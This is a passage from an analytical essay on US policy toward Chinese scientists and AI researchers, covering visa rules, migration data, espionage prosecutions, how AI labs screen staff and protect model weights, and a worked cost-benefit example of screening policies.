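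Ellis wanted the government to revive the program, and some members of Congress agreed. The House of Representatives passed a bill in September 2024 to create a successor aimed at the Chinese Communist Party, but the Senate did not take it up. Prosecutors have still brought similar cases. In June 2025 they charged Yunqing Jian, a Chinese postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, over samples of a crop fungus that her boyfriend had brought into the country. She pleaded guilty to smuggling and making false statements, and that November a judge sentenced her to the five months she had already spent in jail, to be followed by deportation. Her case resembles that of Zaosong Zheng, whom agents caught at Boston's airport with 21 vials of biological material during the China Initiative. He also pleaded guilty to making false statements and was sentenced to time served, and neither he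 nor Jian was convicted of spying.

### Counting the departures

Xie and colleagues made the most cited attempt to measure whether the China Initiative drove scientists away. They used a publication database to track the institutions authors listed on their papers. (The abstract gives the number of papers as 2.3 million, but the supplement's figure is a thousand times larger.) They identified Chinese scientists by checking surnames against a list of 832 common ones. They counted scientists as having left if their first paper listed an American affiliation and they later published from China without one.

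| Field | Left in 2010 | Left in 2018 | Left in 2021 | Average yearly growth, 2010–18 | Average yearly growth, 2018–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and computer science | 77 | 196 | 298 | 12% | 15% |
| Mathematics and physical science | 149 | 416 | 639 | 14% | 15% |
| Life science | 131 | 393 | 478 | 15% | 7% |
| Social sciences and other | 13 | 57 | 75 | 20% | 10% |
| All fields | 370 | 1,062 | 1,490 | 14% | 12% |

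The counts come from Xie and colleagues, who write that the trend "picked up speed" after 2018. The growth rates are calculated from those counts. The yearly total rose by about 87 people a year before 2018 and by about 143 a year afterward, but percentage growth was slightly slower after the program began. Departures were already rising fast, and the figures for all fields together show no clear break in 2018.

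According to Xie and colleagues, the most prominent undisclosed-ties cases involved grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. If investigations were the main cause of departures, departures should have grown fastest among life scientists, but the growth rate in that group fell by half. The decline came from junior researchers, though, and departures of experienced life scientists rose after 2019.

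The study's design cannot separate the effect of pressure to leave the United States from the effect of China's appeal. Chinese universities were offering large research budgets, good pay and high status throughout the period. The pandemic made moving harder in 2020 and 2021, which may have hidden some departures, while the anti-Asian hostility that came with it gave people another reason to go. Scientists also take time to publish from a new address after they move, so some of those counted in 2019 had probably left before the China Initiative could have affected them. The study does not include a comparison with Chinese scientists in Britain or Germany, who could get similar offers from China but did not face the initiative. Such a comparison would help to isolate the initiative's effect.

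The number who left was also small compared with the number who stayed, as the authors say. American universities awarded 5,730 science and engineering doctorates to Chinese students on temporary visas in 2020. In earlier years, about 87 percent of such graduates stayed. If that rate held, roughly 5,000 people from that class joined the American workforce, more than three times the departures counted in 2021. However, many of those graduates went into industry and would not appear in a database of papers.

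### Fear among those who stayed

The second half of the study is a survey of 1,304 faculty members of Chinese origin, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65 percent worried about collaborating with China, 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States and 42 percent were afraid to conduct research. Among those who had won federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more. Of those avoiding grants, 84 percent said they feared legal liability for a mistake on a form, a reasonable worry after Chen's case. Still, 89 percent of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

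These percentages are probably too high. The survey went out through Chinese American professional associations and the Asian American Scholar Forum, which was founded in response to Chen's arrest. People who felt threatened were more likely to answer, and they knew what the survey was for. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that both problems exaggerate the program's impact, though they point out that two similar surveys gave comparable results. Asked why they felt unsafe, 67 percent of respondents named government investigations, but 65 percent also named anti-Asian hate and violence. People who have thought about leaving may also be far from doing so.

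Yongzhen Wang (2024), in *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions*, profiled 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent at 108 American universities. About half had started their faculty careers in 2018 or later, and Wang concludes that the tensions had reduced the number who started earlier. That conclusion does not follow from a single snapshot. If hiring increased the group by 10 percent a year, it would double in a little over seven years, and half its members would be recent arrivals even if nobody had left.

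There is better evidence of damage to scientists who stayed. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, a 2024 study, examined the period after the NIH began investigating undisclosed foreign ties. Scientists who had worked with colleagues in China published less in the life sciences afterward, and their work had less impact. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed for the study said the investigations had hurt their research, and two had lost their NIH funding for several years. According to *Pandora's Box*, an article from the same year, the agency's director, Monica Bertagnolli, conceded that government actions had created a "difficult climate" for Asian American, Asian immigrant and Asian researchers.

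This loss resembles Qian's five years at Caltech without a clearance more than his departure for China, because the country keeps the scientists but gets less of their work. This suggests that counting departures understates the harm such investigations do.

### Visas

Visa rules affect far more people than prosecutions do. In May 2020 President Trump issued Proclamation 10043, which bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering on student or exchange visas if they have ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion", a policy of putting civilian technology to military use. The Biden administration kept the restrictions. According to the NYU Journal of International Law and Politics, they have continued to lead to visa refusals and revocations, often without a predictable pattern.

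On May 28, 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, including those of students with Communist Party connections or "studying in critical fields." He did not say how many students this would affect. China in Space's *America Produces More Qian Xuesens* lists artificial intelligence, quantum technology and space among the fields the government considers critical. The Niskanen Center's *How will revoking Chinese student visas actually work* estimates that one fairly broad reading of "critical fields" covers more than 100,000 students, or about 36 percent of those from mainland China and Hong Kong.

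The administration soon changed direction. In August 2025 Trump said he would admit 600,000 Chinese students, which the White House later said was a total for two years. Brookings' *Can studying in the US survive geopolitics* reports that about 275,000 were enrolled in 2023–24, so the offer roughly matched existing enrollment. Chinese enrollment had already fallen by nearly 100,000 since 2019.

A month later Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B, the work visa many foreign graduates use to start their careers in the United States. The order was to last a year unless he extended it. The fee applied to every nationality, but guidance that October exempted students who switched to an H-1B from inside the country, so employers trying to recruit from abroad were most affected.

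Supporters of tighter limits make a security argument. The National Association of Scholars' *Statement on Trump Administration's Chinese Student Visa Policy* applauded Rubio's announcement, citing the danger of Chinese espionage in universities. Ellis writes that China has sent thousands of military officers to Western universities, usually without revealing who they were. Stopping such people at the border takes less work than investigating them later and doesn't require proving a crime, but a rule designed to do this can easily catch the wrong people. Lawfare, discussing an earlier proposal to restrict student visas, objected that most of the academics who had broken the rules were postdoctoral researchers on exchange visas, which the proposal did not cover. It added that turning students away would make it harder for American intelligence to recruit them as sources.

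Opponents mainly point to the people who stay. U.S. News and World Report's *Don’t Close the Door on Chinese Talent* (2025) cites a Georgetown University estimate that more than 50,000 Chinese visa holders with American doctorates in science and engineering had remained over 25 years. CNAS's *Trump’s Crackdown on Foreign Students Is a Gift to China* (2025) argues that unpredictable enforcement can do as much harm as the rules. It reports that roughly 1,400 international students and scholars lost their visas or exchange records in about a month, some of them over traffic tickets that courts had dismissed.

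Qian's life is a less clear warning than the essays suggest. If the United States had refused him a visa in 1935, it would have lost one of the founders of JPL, and China would not have received a man with fifteen years' experience of American rocketry. A supporter of visa limits could cite him as a reason not to train Chinese engineers. But most of those engineers do not take their training home, and Qian himself returned to his American job after visiting China in 1947.

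## What AI researchers take with them, and how labs screen

Most of the leading Chinese AI researchers who worked in the United States in 2019 were still there six years later. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed up on a random sample of authors from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2019, 100 of them were at American institutions and had a first degree from a Chinese university, a rough proxy for being born in China. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Historically, about 90 percent of Chinese researchers who came for doctorates had stayed, so the China Initiative and the pandemic had at most a small effect on this group.

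The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 92 percent. The count also uses the location of an institution's headquarters, so a researcher at an American company's Beijing laboratory would apparently count as having stayed. There is little sign that the best people left. The ten who went to China include two company founders, two leaders at large technology companies and five professors, but the 87 who stayed include forty professors and three founders of American start-ups.

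### The researchers who never come

A bigger change is that more researchers are staying in China from the start. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a September 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, traced more than 10,000 authors from NeurIPS 2025 and found that 41 percent worked in China and 34 percent in the United States. In 2022, 27 percent had worked in China and 46 percent in the United States. People with Chinese first degrees made up 57 percent of the 2025 sample, and 69 percent of them worked in China, up from 57 percent in 2022.

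The sample covers about 40 percent of the conference's authors. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, notes that the career histories came from what researchers entered on the conference's submission platform. The sample probably underrepresents frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models, because they now keep much of their best work unpublished.

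In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Ma attributes the shift partly to visas becoming harder to get and partly to the "formidable" industry China has built, where he says pay is "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's. His data cannot separate the two causes.

American AI nonetheless depends more on Chinese researchers than it did before. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites an estimate that 38 percent of top AI researchers at American organizations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities, and Ma and Yang found that this share rose by four percentage points over the next three years. China now produces so many AI researchers that they can fill a larger share of American posts even if a smaller fraction go abroad. Seven of the eleven researchers Meta named for its new Superintelligence Lab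 in 2025 were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

The most quoted figure from the Carnegie data is a ratio of 30 to 1, which news reports have made hard to interpret. It compares people with Chinese first degrees who work in the United States to people with American first degrees who work in China. The ratio was 30 to 1 in 2025, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. The *New York Times* report of October 2026, which The Straits Times reprinted as *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), describes the second group as having made "the opposite journey". IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) turned this into one researcher moving from the United States to China for every 30 Chinese researchers in America, which sounds like the rate at which Chinese researchers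 return to China.

The ratio doesn't measure how many researchers return to China. A Chinese graduate who spends ten years in California and then goes home counts as a Chinese researcher working in China, the same as one who never left. By this method Qian, who took his first degree in Shanghai, would count after 1955 as talent that China had retained. The study's net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States closely matches the difference between the number who work there and the number who took a first degree there, so it reflects moves over whole careers rather than in a single year.

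These counts can't yet show the full effect of recent visa limits because, as IANS notes, many of the researchers in the 2025 sample decided to go to America years earlier. They do show that the United States has mostly kept the Chinese AI researchers it already had, while more of their younger colleagues never come. Qian's story is a poor guide to the loss of those younger researchers, because he left after twenty years in the country.

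### Yang Zhilin

In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that many analysts ranked with the best from American labs. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, had earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, and Americans began to ask why he had not stayed in the United States.

Yang could have found work. According to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), he finished in four years instead of the usual six or so, had interned at Google and Meta, and had openings at Apple, Stanford and MIT. He went back to China in 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang date his return to 2023, but that is when he founded Moonshot. According to Wikipedia's *Yang Zhilin*, he returned to work on a company he had co-founded in 2016, while still a student, which made AI software for sales teams.

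Yang's adviser, Russ Salakhutdinov, has publicly dismissed the rumors that visa trouble drove him out. *Moonshot AI's Zhilin Yang had job offer from Apple, former professor says* (Combs, 2026) quotes Salakhutdinov as saying that Yang was "quite determined to go back and build a start-up" and would have regretted it for the rest of his life if he hadn't tried. Friends also drew him home. Caixin Global (2026) reports that he knew two of Moonshot's co-founders from Tsinghua University, one of whom was the guitarist in his student band.

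This is one man's recollection, seven years later, of a student he admired. Salakhutdinov also called American immigration "quite intimidating and uncertain", even for the best graduates, and Yang might have been tempted to start his company in Pittsburgh if getting a green card had been easier. But the evidence suggests that Yang was drawn to China. Unlike Qian, he was free to leave, and nobody had accused him of anything.

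Most of what Yang took with him was public. He was a lead author on Transformer-XL and XLNet, two widely cited methods for processing text that anyone could read about. He left about three years before ChatGPT came out, so he cannot have taken home the methods that American labs developed afterward. He also took four years of training and the judgment that comes from working with leading researchers.

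Yao Shunyu's move is closer to what the labs fear. KrASIA reports that Yao, a top researcher at OpenAI, left for the Chinese company Tencent, so he took recent experience at a frontier lab with him. Chinese companies now seek out such people, and several had recruiting booths at NeurIPS. A doctoral student at the University of Texas estimated that 30 percent of the AI researchers around them go back to China, three times the share in Sheehan and Zhuang's older group. One student's estimate is weak evidence, but it covers younger researchers who decided more recently whether to return.

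### DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model alarmed American investors in early 2025, is the usual counterexample to the idea that China needs returnees. In April 2025, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, studied the 223 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's early papers. In June 2026 they extended the study to 356 researchers across seven papers. They could trace the careers of 271, of whom 145 (53.5 percent) had never studied or held a post outside China.

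These researchers are evidence that China could now build a strong AI company even if no one came home from the United States, which was not true of rocketry in 1955. But DeepSeek's core researchers look less home-grown than the rest. Of the 31 who worked on all seven papers, only ten had spent their whole careers in China. The 80 authors with some American affiliation were also the most accomplished, averaging 4,108 citations each.

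Most of these 80 are now in China, which Johnston and Zegart treat as a failure of American retention. The sample can't support that conclusion because it consists of people who wrote papers for a Chinese company, so it leaves out nearly everyone who trained in America and stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang's study is a better measure of retention because they chose their 100 researchers first and then checked where they went.

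### What can leak

Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) and training code are files, so someone can copy them without moving to China or even quitting. But people mostly learn tacit knowledge by working together. This includes knowing which experiments are likely to fail and how to rescue a large training run that has gone wrong.

Linwei Ding's case shows how an employee can take files out of a company. Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that made its AI chips more efficient. According to his indictment, he began copying confidential files in May 2022. He pasted the contents into a notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. In late 2023, while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building so that he appeared to be at work.

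On January 29, 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he stole thousands of pages. Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026) lists material on Google's own AI chips, graphics processors and networking hardware. The charges did not involve model weights, but he could have taken weights in much the same way if he had been able to open them.

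*Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, says Ding stole the material "on behalf of the Chinese government". Economic espionage requires only that the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, whether or not that government asked for it. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) describes his aim as building a start-up in China. A background check in 2019 would probably have found nothing, because, according to prosecutors, he started copying the material in 2022.

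A rival can also learn from a model without any employee's help. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. O'Brien (2026) reports in *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own* that Beijing calls such accusations "groundless". If Anthropic is right, Moonshot obtained American know-how in a way that didn't depend on where Yang studied and that staff screening could not have prevented.

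Tacit knowledge is harder to steal, but also harder to keep sharing across borders. A scholar at a Singapore institute, quoted in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), expects famous researchers and founders to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," he said. That would slow China's learning from America, but also America's learning from China, which matters more now that Chinese labs do leading work.

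### How labs screen their staff

AI companies check identity, work history and criminal records before hiring, as most large companies do. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that Google and OpenAI had stepped up their vetting of staff and applicants because of worries about Chinese espionage. Such checks can catch a false résumé or an undisclosed second job, but they are much less likely to catch someone who decides to steal only after being screened.

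Labs therefore also limit what people can reach once inside. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI told staff about sensitive projects only if they worked on them, kept some technology on computers cut off from the internet, and blocked outside connections unless someone had approved them. Anthropic announced the same year that access to its model weights would require a second person's authorization, and that it would limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. Weights are very large files, so a slow connection gives security staff time to notice a theft.

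The US government adds a rule that depends on nationality. When an employer shows controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, export regulations treat this as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. A company in California may need a license before an engineer explains a controlled chip-making process to a Chinese colleague. The rule exempts published research, and it doesn't apply to American citizens or permanent residents. Qian had been a permanent resident since 1947, so the rule would not have covered him, though he would still have needed a security clearance for secret work.

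The rule affects chip companies more than people who train models, because much AI software is not on the control list. A lab can keep a Chinese national away from a particular controlled technology, but it usually cannot reject an applicant for being Chinese. Federal law forbids most employers to reject people for their national origin, and in 2023 the Justice Department warned companies against using export rules as a reason to hire only citizens.

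### Screening by nationality

Supporters of stricter rules argue that Beijing can put pressure on researchers. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to assist state intelligence work, and a researcher with parents in China may find it hard to refuse. Michael Ellis argues that China's recruiters seek out people of Chinese descent, and his argument applies to AI labs too. A lab can't watch everyone closely, so supporters would have it start with the people a foreign intelligence service is most likely to approach.

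As a compromise, a report from CNAS, a Washington security think tank, recommended a "weaponized brain drain" of China's top AI researchers, provided that their employers kept them on "nonsensitive research areas" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). This would deny China their work and limit what they could leak. But it would put them roughly where Qian was after 1950, employed and respected and shut out of the most important part of his field. An ambitious researcher has little reason to accept that when a company in Beijing offers similar pay and full access.

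Opponents also point out that citizenship is a crude sign of risk. Screening by citizenship misses thieves of other nationalities and puts thousands of honest people under suspicion to find a few dishonest ones. If more than a third of the top researchers in American AI have Chinese degrees, a lab that treats them all as risks will struggle to staff its projects.

Labs could guard against thieves of any nationality by requiring two people to approve access to weights, recording large downloads and letting fewer staff open the most valuable files. These controls would also have been more likely to stop Ding than a closer look at his nationality, which Google already knew. But they slow everyone's work, and they don't stop people from leaving with what they know.

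Qian is largely absent from this argument. Sheehan and Zhuang do not mention him, and he does not appear in the published findings of the 2026 Carnegie study. Writers who do cite him, such as Shellen Wu and Kathleen Kingsbury, are concerned with how the government treats scientists and students. None of them applies his case to a company's decision about who may open a file. The comparison is loose, because a lab can dismiss a researcher but cannot order a deportation or forbid anyone to leave the country. China, however, has restricted the exit of people who break its export controls since September 15, 2026, according to The News International.

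### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A lab has 1,000 researchers, two of whom would pass on secrets. Its screening check catches 80 percent of leakers and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. On average, the check flags 1.6 of the two leakers and about 50 of the 998 innocent researchers, so a person it flags is about 97 percent likely to be innocent.

Removing everyone the lab flags prevents 1.6 leaks but also drives out 50 innocent researchers, so it is worthwhile only if one leak does more harm than about 31 departures. Suppose each departure costs $2 million, or $100 million in all. If a leak costs $20 million, the policy saves only $32 million, so it is a mistake. If a leak costs $1 billion, the policy saves $1.6 billion and is worthwhile, though still unfair to the 50.

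The table compares this policy with four others, assuming that 300 of the 1,000 researchers are Chinese nationals. The last column shows how many departures one leak must outweigh for each policy to be worthwhile.

| Policy | Leakers removed | Innocent people removed | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everyone | 1.6 | 50 | 31 |
| Check everyone, then recheck those flagged | 1.3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Check only Chinese nationals, if both leakers are among them | 1.6 | 15 | 9 |
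| Check only Chinese nationals, if one leaker is among them | 0.8 | 15 | 19 |
| Remove all Chinese nationals, if both leakers are among them | 2 | 298 | 149 |

The best numerical argument for checking only Chinese nationals is that it reduces the number of people wrongly flagged. But if one of the two leakers is not a Chinese national, the lab misses that person. Removing every Chinese national does by far the most harm, even when both leakers are Chinese nationals. A second check does more good than either policy, as long as it relies on different evidence and does not repeat the first check's mistakes.

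Nobody knows the real numbers. If only one researcher in 5,000 would leak, the break-even for checking everyone rises from 31 to over 300. If each wrongful removal also frightens one colleague into leaving, the break-even doubles. Most researchers who leave can be replaced, but the average cost of $2 million per departure leaves out what a rival gains from an exceptional one, and that gain accounted for most of the harm of losing Qian.

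The harm from a leak varies just as much. Ma and Yang note that Chinese open models follow new American ones every few months, so stolen weights may quickly lose their commercial value. The weights could still be dangerous before then if the thief removed the safeguards and used the model for cyberattacks.

### When AI does the research

All these calculations assume that research ability depends mainly on people, which is becoming less true as AI agents do a growing share of the research at leading labs. A researcher who leaves such a lab loses access to those agents and the chips they run on. Qian could teach from memory and published books, but someone used to directing hundreds of hours of machine work will get less done at a company with weaker models. One departure therefore probably matters less for routine research than it did a few years ago.

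Losing a researcher may matter more if that person is one of the few who decide what the AI agents should work on. If agents do most of the other work, a rival that hires one person with good judgment can use a large amount of computing power to act on that judgment.

AI agents' skill is stored in their weights. As agents take over more of the research, a thief who copies the weights gets some of the know-how that a rival could once get only by hiring people. This makes guarding the weights more urgent and weakens the case for driving away honest researchers to protect what they know.
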